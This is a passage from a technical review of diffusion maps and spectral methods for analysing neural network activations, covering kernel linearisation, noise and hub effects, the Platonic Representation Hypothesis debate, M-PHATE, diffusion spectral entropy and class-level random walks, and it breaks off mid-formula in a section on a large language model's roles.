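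The effective dimension also doesn't account for curvature. For example, a circle can be mapped into 4,096 dimensions by describing each point with the cosine and sine of its angle, of twice its angle, and so on up to 2,048 times its angle. The result is a closed curve with one intrinsic dimension, but its effective dimension is 4,096 because the coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance. With 1,000 evenly spaced points, adjacent points are about as far apart as any others. With 10,000, the squared distance between adjacent points is only a quarter of the typical value, so a narrow kernel can link points mainly to their neighbours along the curve. A diffusion map can therefore still work when most pairs are about equally far apart, provided that the data are dense enough for each point to have some truly close neighbours.

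Trained networks appear to put most of their variation in a few directions. When Koepke and colleagues compared image models with language models on photographs and long captions, three directions carried 80% of the weight in CKA. CKA favours directions with large variance, so this result doesn't give a value for D, but it is far from what isotropic noise (equal in all directions) would produce.

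Intrinsic dimension also seems to change with training. In *Assessing Neural Network Representations During Training Using Data Diffusion Spectra*, Liao, Liu and colleagues (2023) measured it by the entropy of the diffusion matrix's eigenvalues. This entropy fell during training in networks that generalised, and held steady or rose in networks trained on corrupted labels. However, if the bandwidth is so small that the kernel isolates every point, the entropy is at its maximum whatever the data, so values from different checkpoints are comparable only if the bandwidth suits all of them.

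### When a kernel becomes linear

El Karoui (2010) proved in *The spectrum of kernel random matrices* that, for a large class of high-dimensional data, diffusion maps lose their intended advantage over PCA, which is the ability to follow curves.

The proof covers kernels that depend on distances and kernels that depend on inner products. For the second kind, the similarity of points i and j is f(xᵢ·xⱼ/d), where f is some smooth function. Between different points, xᵢ·xⱼ/d is tiny, around 0.016 for Gaussian noise at d = 4,096. Any smooth function is nearly straight over so short a range, so

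f(xᵢ·xⱼ/d) ≈ constant + f′(0) · xᵢ·xⱼ/d,

with an extra constant on the diagonal. The approximation isn't obviously good enough, because the matrix has n² entries and many small errors can add up to a large one. El Karoui shows that the second-order errors amount to adding the same constant everywhere and that the third-order ones vanish.

The constant part of the matrix produces the constant pattern, which we discard anyway, and the extra diagonal shifts all the eigenvalues equally. What remains is the matrix of inner products, whose eigenvectors are the coordinates that PCA gives to each point. The Gaussian kernel behaves the same way, because with 4ε = 2d it splits into three factors:

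exp(−|x − y|²/2d) = exp(−|x|²/2d) · exp(−|y|²/2d) · exp(x·y/d).

In high dimensions the lengths are nearly equal, so the first two factors hardly vary, and the third is a smooth function of the inner product. For example, the kernel finds the two groups of 500, but PCA does too.

For inner-product kernels, the theorem needs these conditions:

- The number of points and the number of dimensions grow together, in a bounded ratio.
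- Each data vector is a fixed linear mixture of independent random numbers with mean 0, variance 1 and slightly more than four finite moments.
- The largest variance in any direction stays bounded, and the average variance per dimension settles to a limit.
- The function f stays the same as d grows. It has three continuous derivatives near zero and one near the typical value of |x|²/d.

Smoothness is the least important of these. *The Spectrum of Random Inner-product Kernel Matrices* (2012) restates the result for kernels that are smooth only near the origin. Do and Vu (2012), in *The spectrum of random kernel matrices*, reduce the smoothness requirement to a minimum for many types of data when only the overall distribution of the eigenvalues is needed.

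The third condition matters much more. The effective dimension is at least the total variance divided by the largest variance in any direction, so if the total grows in proportion to d while the largest variance stays bounded, the effective dimension must also grow in proportion to d. A layer with 4,096 units and an effective dimension of 20 is therefore very different from the data in the theorem. El Karoui similarly notes that vectors in these models lie close to a sphere and are almost at right angles to one another, which may or may not be true of real data.

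The fourth condition is also restrictive, because keeping f fixed means keeping the bandwidth proportional to the typical squared distance. The theorem therefore does not cover a much narrower kernel that responds only to unusually close pairs.

The simplest check for a given layer is to fit each leading diffusion coordinate as a weighted sum of the activations and test the fit on held-out inputs. If the fit is nearly perfect, the diffusion map has found what PCA would have found with less computation.

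### Noise, and why the diagonal matters

If each point has independent noise of variance σ² in each of d dimensions, the noise increases the squared distance between any two points by about 2σ²d. When d is large, this increase is nearly the same for all pairs, so the noise multiplies every off-diagonal similarity by about exp(−2σ²d/4ε). The diagonal entries stay at 1 because each point's distance to itself is still zero.

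In a hypothetical example, two groups of ten points have similarity 0.8 within each group and 0.05 between groups, and noise multiplies every off-diagonal similarity by 0.01.

| | Pattern that separates the groups | Patterns inside a group |
|---|---|---|
| No noise, diagonal kept | 0.885 | 0.023 |
| Noise, diagonal kept | 0.991 | 0.921 |
| With or without noise, diagonal set to zero | 0.870 | −0.104 |

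If we keep the diagonal, noise makes the walker stay put at almost every step, and the gap between slow and fast patterns nearly closes. If we set it to zero, every remaining entry in a row contains the factor of 0.01, which cancels when we divide by the row sum. Landa, Coifman and Kluger (2020) give this reason for setting the diagonal to zero in *Doubly-Stochastic Normalization of the Gaussian Kernel is Robust to Heteroskedastic Noise*. (The last eigenvalue is slightly negative because a walker that can't stay where it is tends to alternate.)

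Removing the diagonal isn't enough when some points are noisier than others. The noise multiplies the similarity of i and j by aᵢaⱼ, where aᵢ is smaller for noisier points. Dividing by the row sum cancels aᵢ but leaves aⱼ, so the walker drifts towards clean points. Suppose aᵢ is 0.1 throughout one group and 1 throughout the other. Without noise, the walker leaves either group with probability 0.065. With noise, it leaves the noisy group with probability 0.41 and the clean group with probability 0.007. On the map, the noisy group then looks like the outer part of the clean one.

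The diffusion map's own density correction (α = 1) removes the factor aᵢaⱼ but introduces a new imbalance. In this example it overshoots, and the probability of leaving becomes 0.012 for the noisy group and 0.29 for the clean one.

Landa and colleagues propose doubly stochastic scaling instead, which gives each point i a positive number sᵢ so that the rows and columns of the matrix with entries sᵢ k(i, j) sⱼ all add up to 1. If the diagonal is zero and all other similarities are positive, exactly one set of such numbers exists. If noise multiplies each similarity k(i, j) by aᵢaⱼ, each sᵢ is divided by aᵢ, so the scaled matrix is the same as it would be without noise. In the example, this restores the probability of 0.065 for both groups. A short loop computes the numbers by repeatedly replacing each sᵢ with 1 divided by the sum of k(i, j) sⱼ over j.

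They prove that, after doubly stochastic scaling, the noisy matrix approaches the clean one as the dimension d grows, with an error that shrinks as 1/√d. The proof assumes that the number of points and the bandwidth stay fixed, that the noise is independent from point to point, and that its variance in any single direction is at most a constant divided by d. The total noise can still be larger than the signal, and it can differ between points by any factor. In their simulations, the usual row normalisation gave biased results when noise levels differed between points. Doubly stochastic scaling also helped on measurements of gene activity in single cells.

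How well this applies to activations depends on what counts as noise. A network normally produces the same activations for the same input, so "noise" has to mean variation unrelated to the variable we want, such as a text's exact wording. If wording affects thousands of directions slightly and independently for each text, the theorem roughly applies. If it mostly affects a few directions, or affects similar texts in similar ways, no scaling of this kind will remove its effect.

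### Hubs and false bridges

A hub is a point that appears among the nearest neighbours of many others. Hubs cannot form in two dimensions, where a point can be the single nearest neighbour of at most six others, but in high dimensions there is no such practical limit.

Even Gaussian noise produces hubs, because shorter vectors lie nearer to the centre and so nearer to the other points. If we list the ten nearest neighbours of each of 1,000 points, the average point appears in ten lists. A point whose squared length is two standard deviations below average appears in about 75, and one two standard deviations above appears in almost none. These figures hardly change with the dimension d once it is large.

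On a nearest-neighbour graph, a hub puts many unrelated points within two steps of each other. With a full Gaussian kernel, a hub acts like a clean point among noisy ones, because the kernel contains the factor exp(−|xⱼ|²/4ε). Doubly stochastic scaling also cancels this factor. It makes every column sum to 1, so the walk's transition probabilities into each point have the same total.

A false bridge is a link between parts of the data that should be far apart, and its effect depends on the shape of the data. Clusters can tolerate a few false links. If a share w of the steps from each of two equal groups crosses to the other, the pattern that separates the groups has eigenvalue 1 − 2w. With 1% of steps crossing, the pattern lasts about 50 steps and is still easy to find, but with 30% it lasts about one. Curves may be less tolerant. If the points lie in single file, one strong link between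 the two ends turns the line into a ring, and the ends get nearly equal coordinates when they should be at opposite extremes. A thick band of points is safer because the random walk has many other routes.

Sparse data make false bridges more likely, since every point has a nearest neighbour even if nothing resembles it. Koepke and colleagues looked up the nearest neighbours of 1,024 Wikipedia captions, first among the captions themselves and then among a million. In the language model OpenLLaMA, the average cosine similarity between a caption and its nearest neighbour rose from 0.50 to 0.76. Some of the neighbours found in the small set were unrelated in meaning to the caption, because the set contained no better match.

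### Do separately trained networks agree on neighbours?

Wolfram and Schein found that each pair of their language models shared significantly more neighbours at matching relative depths than elsewhere, so the shared neighbours aren't just accidents of high dimension. But we need to know how much overlap chance alone would produce, and researchers have argued about this for most of 2026.

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, holds that increasingly capable networks converge towards one shared representation of the world, whether they train on images or text. Their main evidence was neighbour overlap on 1,024 captioned images. For each image-caption pair, they found the ten nearest images in a vision model and the ten nearest captions in a language model, and counted the pairs that appeared in both lists. More capable language models had higher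 overlap with vision models.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) points out that unrelated activations have similarity scores above zero. For neighbour overlap, the chance level is k/(n − 1) for k neighbours among n inputs, or about 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs. For CKA, the chance level grows with the width of the layers relative to the number of inputs, so bigger networks get higher scores even when their activations are unrelated. Studies also tend to report the best score over all pairs of layers, which favours deeper networks because they have more pairs to choose from.

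Gröger and colleagues correct the scores by shuffling the captions so that they no longer match the images, recomputing the best score over all the layers, and repeating this many times. They set the new zero at the value that only 5% of these shuffled scores exceed, and rescale so that a perfect score is still 1. After this correction, the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability across 204 pairs of vision and language models fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks converge on which inputs are near each other, but not on overall geometry.

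They also report that networks don't agree on local distances, based on CKA with a narrow Gaussian kernel, which showed no agreement after correction. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a kernel narrow enough to isolate every point gives nearly the same kernel matrix for any network and any shuffling of the captions, so no pair of networks could score above chance.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that the correction itself may have removed the global trend. They derive the exact average of CKA under shuffling:

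chance level = √(D₁D₂) / (n − 1),

where D₁ and D₂ are the effective dimensions of the two snapshots. With 1,024 inputs, two layers of effective dimension 20 score 0.02 by chance, and two of effective dimension 200 score 0.20. When we shuffle and take the best score over all layers, the layers with the highest effective dimension set the threshold, even if the real agreement is somewhere else.

Suppose a small model's best score is 0.40 and its highest chance level is 0.10, while a large model's are 0.45 and 0.25. The corrected scores are 0.33 and 0.27, so the large model looks less similar than the small one. If the chance level at the large model's best-matching layer is only 0.10, correcting at that layer would have given it a score of 0.39. In the LLaMA family, correction changed the correlation between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues fixed the layer in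 advance, at middle depth or at the end, the trend kept its sign. They regard global convergence as an open question, which seems right to me on this evidence.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that Gröger and colleagues changed two things at once by comparing a local measure that uses only neighbours' identities with global measures that use distances. For a global measure that also ignores distances, the paper uses the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the points. After the same correction, all 204 pairs of models shared significantly more of these links than expected by chance, and the overlap generally rose with model size.

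Comparing minimum spanning trees is less global than it sounds, because a tree always includes the link from each point to its nearest neighbour. Shi et al. found that such links made up about 88% of those the models shared. The number of other shared links exceeded chance, but without an established trend in model size. The results of You et al. fit this, since their tree measure had a rank correlation of 0.968 with neighbour overlap.

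Their results on distances are more informative, and show that when two networks share a neighbour, its distance matches only loosely between them. They weighted each shared link by how closely its length matched in the two networks, after putting both sets of distances on a common scale. With a tolerant weighting, neighbour overlap kept 86% of its value, which corresponds to a typical mismatch of very roughly 15 to 20%. With a weighting that required a match to about 1%, it kept 6% of its value, and the trend with model size flattened.

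Agreement on neighbours also depends on scale. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the candidate set from 1,024 to 15 million, the overlap between the vision model DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA at ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The overlap stayed stable when they let the number of neighbours grow to 1% of the set. Ten neighbours among 1,024 is also about 1%, so the original evidence concerned broad categories. Shi and colleagues reply that using the same number of neighbours in a larger set tests agreement over shorter distances, which explains at least part of the fall. But the fall wasn't inevitable, because pairs of models that both used images, or both used text, still had overlaps between 0.35 and 0.62 on the enlarged sets.

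Hubs can inflate all of these scores. If two networks agreed only on how central each input is, their overlap at ten neighbours in the Gaussian example with 1,000 points would be about 0.065, more than six times the chance level. Shuffling can't correct for this because it also removes the match between the two networks' hubs. These studies scale each vector to length 1, but an input whose vector lies close to the average direction can still be a hub.

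Loose agreement on distances needn't mean that the networks have learned different things. Shi and colleagues analyse a simple model in which two networks learn from the same data with different contrastive objectives, which reward a network for placing related inputs close together. If the squared distance between two inputs is D in the first network, it approaches

2(1 − exp(−D/2t))

in the second, where t is a constant in the training objective. The order of the distances is the same, so the networks agree on every neighbour. But with t = 0.1, squared distances of 1 and 2 in the first network become 1.99 and 2.00 in the second. Here long distances become nearly equal because of the training objective, whatever the dimension. Short ones simply grow by a factor of 1/t, so a narrow kernel would give the two networks nearly the same diffusion map once we adjusted the bandwidth, and a wide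 kernel would not.

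## Applying diffusion maps to activations across training

Researchers have built random walks from the activations of real networks, using hidden units, inputs or whole networks as the points. Some studies follow a network through training. Others compare the layers of one trained network, or compare many trained networks. These comparisons don't require checkpoints, but they can't show when a coordinate appears. Most of the networks are image classifiers.

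### Hidden units at every epoch

Gigante and colleagues introduced the oldest of these methods, Multislice PHATE (M-PHATE), in 2019. It treats each hidden unit at each epoch as a separate point, so their main example, a digit-reading network with 192 units trained for 300 epochs, has 57,600 points.

They first standardise each point's list of activations by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. Most of the variation in the raw lists came from each unit's bias, a constant term that is the same for every input. Dividing by the standard deviation removes each unit's arbitrary scale. After standardising, the squared distance between two units over p images is

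d² = 2p(1 − r),

where r is the correlation between their activations. Two units are therefore close if they rise and fall on the same images. They are as far apart as possible if one rises whenever the other falls, although the next layer could make the same use of either by flipping the sign of a weight and adjusting its bias.

M-PHATE links these points with two kernels. Within an epoch, the similarity of units i and j is

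exp(−(d/σᵢ)^α),

where σᵢ is the distance from unit i to its kth nearest neighbour in that epoch. (This α sets how sharply similarity falls with distance and has nothing to do with the density correction.) Across epochs, M-PHATE links each unit only to itself, with similarity

exp(−d²/ε²),

where ε is the same for all units and epochs. It is the average distance from a unit to its κth nearest neighbour among its own copies at other epochs. All other similarities are zero, so the walker can change unit or change epoch but can't do both in one step. In the example, fewer than 1% of the kernel's 3.3 billion entries are nonzero.

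The varying bandwidth σᵢ keeps every unit connected to some others, even in an epoch where all units are far apart. A bandwidth that also adapted across epochs would hide changes in the speed of training, because it would widen whenever a unit changed quickly. Suppose ε equals the distance between two copies of a unit with correlation 0.9. Copies with correlation 0.99 then have similarity 0.90, and copies with correlation 0.5 have similarity 0.007, so a sudden change in a unit almost disconnects it from its earlier copies.

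Gigante and colleagues average this matrix with its transpose, because σᵢ differs between units, and divide each row by its sum to get a Markov matrix. Unlike the usual diffusion map, PHATE then takes the logarithms of the t-step probabilities, measures the straight-line distances between rows of logarithms, and arranges the points in two or three dimensions to match those distances as closely as possible. The plot's axes are therefore not diffusion coordinates and have no eigenvalues or timescales. The reason for this step is that a diffusion map needs as many coordinates as the data have dimensions, which may be too many to plot.

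To check the pictures, Gigante and colleagues counted how many of a unit's ten nearest neighbours in the original data were still among its ten nearest in the picture. They also correlated how fast units moved in the picture with the rate of change in validation loss (the error on images not used for training).

| Method | Neighbours kept within an epoch | Neighbours kept across epochs | Correlation with change in loss |
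|---|---|---|---|
| M-PHATE | 0.26 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Diffusion map, same kernel | 0.19 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Diffusion map, ordinary kernel | 0.09 | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| PHATE, ordinary kernel | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| t-SNE, ordinary kernel | 0.06 | 0.96 | −0.04 |

t-SNE is a popular method for drawing high-dimensional data in two dimensions. The special kernel clearly helps, since it also doubles the diffusion map's score within an epoch. Ten units drawn at random from the other 191 would score 0.05, so PHATE with an ordinary kernel did no better than chance there. But even M-PHATE lost about three-quarters of the neighbours within an epoch, so we shouldn't conclude much from two particular units being side by side.

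The broad layout is more trustworthy. The units moved far between early epochs, then less and less as training converged. In later epochs, units that responded most to the same digit moved closer together, and many of these groups contained units from different layers.

### Forgetting and memorising

Gigante and colleagues used M-PHATE to study catastrophic forgetting, in which a network trained on several tasks in turn loses its ability to do the earlier ones. Their networks had two layers of 400 units and trained on five tasks for four epochs each. Each task was to tell two digits apart. The networks had either separate outputs for each task, one shared yes-or-no output, or one output for each of the ten digits. Gigante and colleagues trained them with a standard optimiser, Adagrad or Adam, or with rehearsal, which replays stored examples from earlier tasks.

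In the pictures, networks that did well tended to keep their structure when the task changed, while the structure of the worst ones collapsed. To measure this, Gigante and colleagues clustered the units in the picture before and after each change of task and compared the clusters with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Each cell below gives the final validation loss over all five tasks, followed by the index:

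| Outputs | Rehearsal | Adagrad | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate for each task | 0.047 / 0.741 | 0.104 / 0.772 | 0.042 / 0.716 |
| One shared | 0.709 / 0.719 | 0.462 / 0.768 | 1.062 / 0.740 |
| One for each digit | 2.904 / 0.614 | 1.884 / 0.632 | 4.156 / 0.466 |

The correlation between loss and index across the nine combinations is about −0.95, but it comes almost entirely from the bottom row. Among the other six combinations, the correlation is −0.12, and Adam with separate outputs, which had the lowest loss of all nine, had the lowest index of the six. The index seems to detect severe forgetting, but on this evidence it can't rank milder cases.

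They also compared eight networks that differed in how much they memorised. Each had three layers of 128 units. Some had a penalty on large weights or large activations, one used dropout (which switches off random units during training), and two learned from random labels or random pixels. The table compares the gap between validation and training loss with the total variance of the points in the picture, added up over epochs:

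| Training | Gap in loss | Variance of the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout | −0.09 | 382 |
| L1 penalty on weights | 0.02 | 141 |
| L2 penalty on weights | 0.03 | 50 |
| No regularisation | 0.04 | 46 |
| L1 penalty on activations | 0.11 | 0.47 |
| L2 penalty on activations | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Random labels | 0.15 | 0.42 |
| Random pixels | 0.92 | 0.03 |

The rank correlation is −0.98. Gigante and colleagues suggest that a network can memorise random labels only by reacting to minute differences between images, so most units respond to very few images and resemble one another. If this is right, we could detect memorisation without validation data. The correlation was still −0.95 when they built the visualisations from training images alone.

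Eight networks is a small sample, though, and their variances fall into two groups, either above 45 or below 0.5. The ordering within each group adds little evidence. The activation penalties also act directly on the values M-PHATE uses, so memorisation may not explain the low variance in those networks. The variance is unstable too. For dropout, it fell from 382 to 59 when the visualisations used training images.

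*Multiway Multislice PHATE* (2024) extends the method to recurrent networks. These networks read a sequence one step at a time, so each unit has activations at every step as well as every epoch. The paper tracks how widely the units spread out in the picture as researchers randomise more of the labels. It describes this spread as a property of the picture, not a direct estimate of the information in the units' responses. The same caution applies to the variances in the table above.

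### Counting slow patterns

When the points are inputs, one can follow training with a single number computed from all the eigenvalues. Liao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Neural Network Representations During Training Using Noise-Resilient Diffusion Spectral Entropy*, define diffusion spectral entropy as

S = −Σᵢ wᵢ log wᵢ, where wᵢ = |λᵢ|ᵗ / Σⱼ |λⱼ|ᵗ.

The exponential of S can be read as an effective number of patterns. The earlier example of four points in two pairs has eigenvalues 1, 0.895, 0.105 and 0.105. At t = 1 the weights are 0.475, 0.425, 0.05 and 0.05, which gives S = 1.02, or 2.8 patterns. At t = 2 the two patterns with eigenvalue 0.105 have almost decayed, and the effective number drops to 2.1, about one for each pair. As t grows further, it falls towards 1, because a random walk with enough steps crosses between the pairs. If no links joined the pairs, two eigenvalues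 would equal 1 and the effective number would approach 2. In general, for k completely separate clusters, S tends to log k as t grows.

The matching measure of mutual information subtracts the average entropy inside each class from the entropy of the whole set:

I = S(all inputs) − Σ_y p(y) S(inputs with label y).

Suppose the labels in the example match the pairs. Each pair on its own has eigenvalues 1 and 0.11 and an entropy of 0.33, so I = 1.02 − 0.33 = 0.69. This is almost exactly log 2, the information in two equally common labels. If each label instead covers one point from each pair, I drops to 0.32. It stays above zero because a smaller set of points has fewer patterns to count, whatever its labels. If the kernel is so narrow that every point is isolated, I reaches its maximum, which is log K for K equally common labels, even if the labels are random. A fair comparison therefore needs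 sets of equal size and a bandwidth that doesn't isolate the points.

Liao and colleagues found that the entropy rises during training. The mutual information with the labels also rises when a network learns something that generalises, but stays flat when it overfits. In slides on the same work, Liu (2023) says the experiments covered three convolutional networks and three vision transformers on three image collections, with three random seeds. When the networks memorised nonsense labels, the mutual information with the labels quickly settled near zero. Mutual information with the input had no consistent trend, rising on handwritten digits and mostly falling on the two collections of colour photographs.

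The rise in entropy is not fully settled, because Liao and colleagues' earlier workshop abstract reported that entropy falls in networks that generalise. Liu's slides suggest how both results could be right. A network whose entropy starts low gains entropy throughout training, while one whose entropy starts high loses some before gaining it. The same initialisation code produced both kinds of network. The direction of change may therefore depend on the starting weights and the length of training, so a rise in entropy is weak evidence of generalisation. The findings on labels are more consistent. Both versions report that mutual information with the labels rises in useful training, and that otherwise it is absent or does not increase.

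Liu also describes an experiment that varied the spread of the initial weights. Networks that started with low entropy converged faster and ended with better performance. But the spread also affects training in other ways, so the low entropy may be a by-product rather than the cause. In a separate test on 962 networks already trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, the mutual information with labels correlated positively with accuracy (p < 0.001). With that many networks, a correlation of only 0.11 would also give p < 0.001, so the p-value doesn't show that the relationship is strong.

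Scaling up the activations can raise the entropy by itself. If we stretch every distance in the four-point example by a factor of √2 and keep the bandwidth fixed, the effective number of patterns rises from 2.8 to 3.2, even though the points still form the same two pairs. When we track this entropy across checkpoints, we should rescale the bandwidth along with the activations, or at least check that the trend doesn't just follow the size of the activation vectors.

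Other researchers use "spectral entropy" for a different quantity that can move in the opposite direction. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) concerns grokking, in which a network starts to generalise long after it has fitted its training data. Its measure is the entropy of the eigenvalues of the activations' covariance matrix, scaled to sum to 1. This entropy is then divided by log d, where d is the number of units, so that it lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the activations in a layer of 512 units change from a round cloud to ten tight, equally spaced clusters. The covariance entropy drops from 1 to about 0.35, because ten such clusters span only nine directions. The diffusion entropy, with a suitable bandwidth and enough steps, rises from nearly 0 to log 10, because the random walk now has ten clusters that it rarely leaves.

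### Steps between classes

Reddy uses a matrix to show which classes a network keeps apart and which it confuses, since a single number can't show this. He first removes each photograph's link to itself. Then, for each photograph, he adds up the probabilities of stepping to each class, and averages these sums over all the photographs in its own class. With K classes, this gives a K-by-K matrix. Its diagonal entries are the chances of staying in the same class, which Reddy calls persistence. Keeping the self-links would inflate persistence.

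Reddy trained three ResNet-18 networks on each of two standard collections, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which have 10 and 100 classes. He took snapshots after the first layer and after each of four later stages, with 100 photographs per class for CIFAR-10 and 20 per class for CIFAR-100. At the narrowest bandwidth tested, two photographs at the median distance have a similarity of exp(−4), or about 0.018. These are the results at that bandwidth:

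| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 95.3% | 78.6% |
| Persistence expected by chance | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Persistence after the first layer | 0.145 | 0.023 |
| Persistence after the last stage | 0.712 | 0.136 |
| Lumpability residual after the first layer | 0.365 | 0.478 |
| Lumpability residual after the last stage | 0.224 | 0.256 |

Persistence rises with depth in both cases. When the walker changes class on CIFAR-10, it most often moves between cats and dogs or between airplanes and ships. CIFAR-100 sorts its classes into groups of five related ones. Of the steps that leave a class, 5.4% go to a related class after the first layer and 8.4% after the last stage. Both figures are above the 4.0% expected by chance, but more than nine-tenths of these steps still go to unrelated classes.

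A persistence of 0.136 seems very low for a network that classifies 79% of photographs correctly. Reddy's theory helps to explain it. He models each class as a Gaussian cloud with average μ and a covariance matrix Σ shared by all classes. In one dimension with variance σ², the difference between a point from class a and a point from class b has mean μₐ − μ_b and variance 2σ². Averaging the Gaussian kernel over that difference gives a constant times

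exp(−(μₐ − μ_b)²/4(ε + σ²)).

Multiplying over all directions gives a constant times exp(−c), where

c = ¼ (μₐ − μ_b)ᵀ (εI + Σ)⁻¹ (μₐ − μ_b).

With a small bandwidth, c is a quarter of the squared whitened distance between the two class averages. With a large one, it is proportional to the ordinary squared distance. If all K classes are equally common and every pair has the same separation c, persistence is

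1 / (1 + (K − 1)e^(−c)).

At c = 3 this gives 0.69 for 10 classes but only 0.17 for 100. Solving for c from the measured values gives about 3.1 for CIFAR-10 and 2.7 for CIFAR-100, so the two kinds of network separate their classes almost equally well by this measure. Most of the difference in persistence comes from the number of other classes the walker can move to. These estimates are rough, especially for CIFAR-100, because the formula averages similarities over a class before dividing by the row sums. This is accurate only if photographs in the same class have similar row sums, and on CIFAR-100 they vary a lot.

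Density correction also has a much larger effect on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. Changing α from 0 to 1 lowers the long-run chance of leaving a class from 0.874 to 0.770 on CIFAR-100, but changes it by only about 0.005 on CIFAR-10.

The class-to-class matrix describes a Markov chain of its own only if the classes are exactly lumpable. To measure the departure from lumpability, Reddy takes the absolute difference between a photograph's probability of stepping to each class and the average for its own class, adds up these differences over all destination classes, and averages the totals over photographs. The residual for CIFAR-10 is 0.224, which means that, on average, about 11% of a photograph's step probability goes to different classes than its class average predicts. Repeated steps of the class-to-class matrix therefore needn't match repeated steps of the full walk.

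At a bandwidth four times as large, the residual after the last stage falls to 0.063 for CIFAR-10 and 0.038 for CIFAR-100. This drop doesn't show that the class label becomes a better coarse-grained variable, because with a wide enough kernel every walker moves uniformly at random and the residual is zero for any grouping of photographs. The fall with depth at a fixed relative bandwidth is more informative, because persistence rises at the same time. Comparing these residuals with those of random groupings of the same size would strengthen the evidence.

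Reddy also compares this matrix with one built from each photograph's 20 nearest neighbours, which can change abruptly when two neighbours are almost equally distant. If a photograph's 20th nearest neighbour is a cat at distance 5.000 and its 21st is a dog at distance 5.001, moving either by slightly more than 0.001 can swap them, which shifts 5% of the photograph's step probability from cats to dogs. A Gaussian kernel gives the cat and the dog nearly the same similarity before and after the move, so the step probabilities barely change. If no activation vector moves by more than δ, no distance changes by more than 2δ. A photograph's 20 nearest neighbours therefore stay the same if the gap between its 20th and 21st distances is greater than 4δ.

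To test this, Reddy added random noise to the last stage's activations, ranging from 0.2% to 5% of the median distance between photographs. The nearest-neighbour matrix changed 4 to 7 times as much as the diffusion matrix on CIFAR-10 and 28 to 40 times as much on CIFAR-100, though both were quite stable. With the most noise on CIFAR-10, 0.02% of the probability moved in the diffusion matrix and 0.08% in the nearest-neighbour matrix. On CIFAR-100, the shares were 0.04% and 1.1%.

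Smoothness probably accounts for only part of this advantage. The Gaussian walk averages over as many as 2,000 photographs and the nearest-neighbour walk over 20, so the Gaussian walk's errors would tend to cancel better even if every photograph kept the same neighbours. Testing a nearest-neighbour graph with 200 neighbours, or a much narrower kernel, would help separate these explanations.

The mathematical guarantee for the Gaussian walk is also much weaker than its measured behaviour. For activation vectors of length at most R, Reddy proves that the total change in a row of step probabilities is at most

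(4R/ε) · exp(R²/ε) · δ.

If the typical squared distance is 2R², as it is for perpendicular vectors of length R, then the narrowest bandwidth is ε = R²/8 and the limit is about 95,000 δ/R. A row's total change can't exceed 2, so this limit is informative only if the activations move by less than about 0.00002 R.

All these measurements are from trained networks. Reddy suggests tracking the matrix throughout training as a natural next step, which would show whether related classes separate late in training. That seems likely because the walker still moves most often between cats and dogs after the network's last stage, but depth in a trained network is a poor substitute for time in training.

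### A map of whole networks

In *Exploring the Manifold of Neural Networks Using Diffusion Geometry*, Abel, Steindl and colleagues (2024) treat each trained network as one point. They record a hidden layer's activations for the same test images in every network, then use a Gaussian kernel to turn each network's activations into a Markov matrix over the images. The distance between two networks is the Frobenius norm of the difference between their Markov matrices. They then use PHATE to map the networks from these distances. As with CKA, the layers can have different widths.

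They mapped three groups of 200 networks: small fully connected networks for handwritten digits, and convolutional networks and ResNets for CIFAR-10. The networks in a group differed only in learning rate, momentum and weight decay. Abel and colleagues then asked how close together the most accurate digit networks were, relative to the average distance between all networks on the same map:

| What the distance compares | Top 10 | Top 20 | Top 30 |
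|---|---|---|---|
| Markov matrices | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Raw distances between inputs | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| Nearest-neighbour graphs | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Weights | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.55 |

On every map the best networks are closer together than average, and the effect is strongest for Markov matrices. This follows partly from how the Markov matrix is defined. If two networks both place the images of each class in a tight cluster, far from the other classes, the walker in each network moves uniformly within its class and never leaves. Their Markov matrices are therefore identical, no matter where the clusters are. Accurate classifiers tend towards this one matrix, so they end up closer together than inaccurate ones, which can fail in many different ways.

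The kernel may contribute too, because it has the same width for every network. Two images at distance 2 have a similarity of only exp(−8), or 0.0003. Abel and colleagues report that the more accurate networks placed classes further apart and spread out the images within each class more. If their distances were large enough to isolate every image, all their Markov matrices would be close to the identity matrix, in which the walker never moves, and would therefore resemble one another. This would also explain why diffusion spectral entropy rose with accuracy in all three groups. (They give t = 0 as the number of steps for this entropy, but then every eigenvalue has equal weight and the entropy is log n for any network, so they presumably used at least one step.)

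The distances between class averages were nearly identical in networks above 93% accuracy, which doesn't follow from the definition. But every network in a group started from the same initial weights, and the ResNets were copies of a pre-trained network, trained for two more epochs. Some of the similarity may come from these shared starting weights, and repeating the experiment with different initial weights would show how much.

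Abel and colleagues suggest using the map to choose training settings. As a test, they took the 30 most accurate digit networks, averaged the two most common combinations of settings among them, and trained a new network, which reached 97.04% accuracy. This procedure doesn't need the map, because they selected the networks by accuracy. They also conclude that accuracy and learning rate change smoothly over the map while momentum and weight decay don't. Their smoothness scores only partly support this, because weight decay has the lowest score of the four for both ResNets and convolutional networks, and a lower score normally means smoother change.

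### Roles in a language model

In *Diffusion Geometry for LLM internals*, an independent project page, Bongartz applies diffusion maps to a much larger network, the 80-layer language model Llama 3.1 70B. His data come from its residual stream, the vector of 8,192 numbers for each token that every layer reads and adds to. The work is not peer-reviewed and covers one finished model, without earlier training checkpoints.

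The model answered questions as its default self and in 20 roles, which ranged from reviewer and teacher to hermit and ghost. Bongartz took the activation vectors of the tokens at each layer, scaled them to length 1, and kept a random 3,000. He linked each point to its 64 nearest neighbours with similarity

exp(−d²/ρᵢρⱼ),

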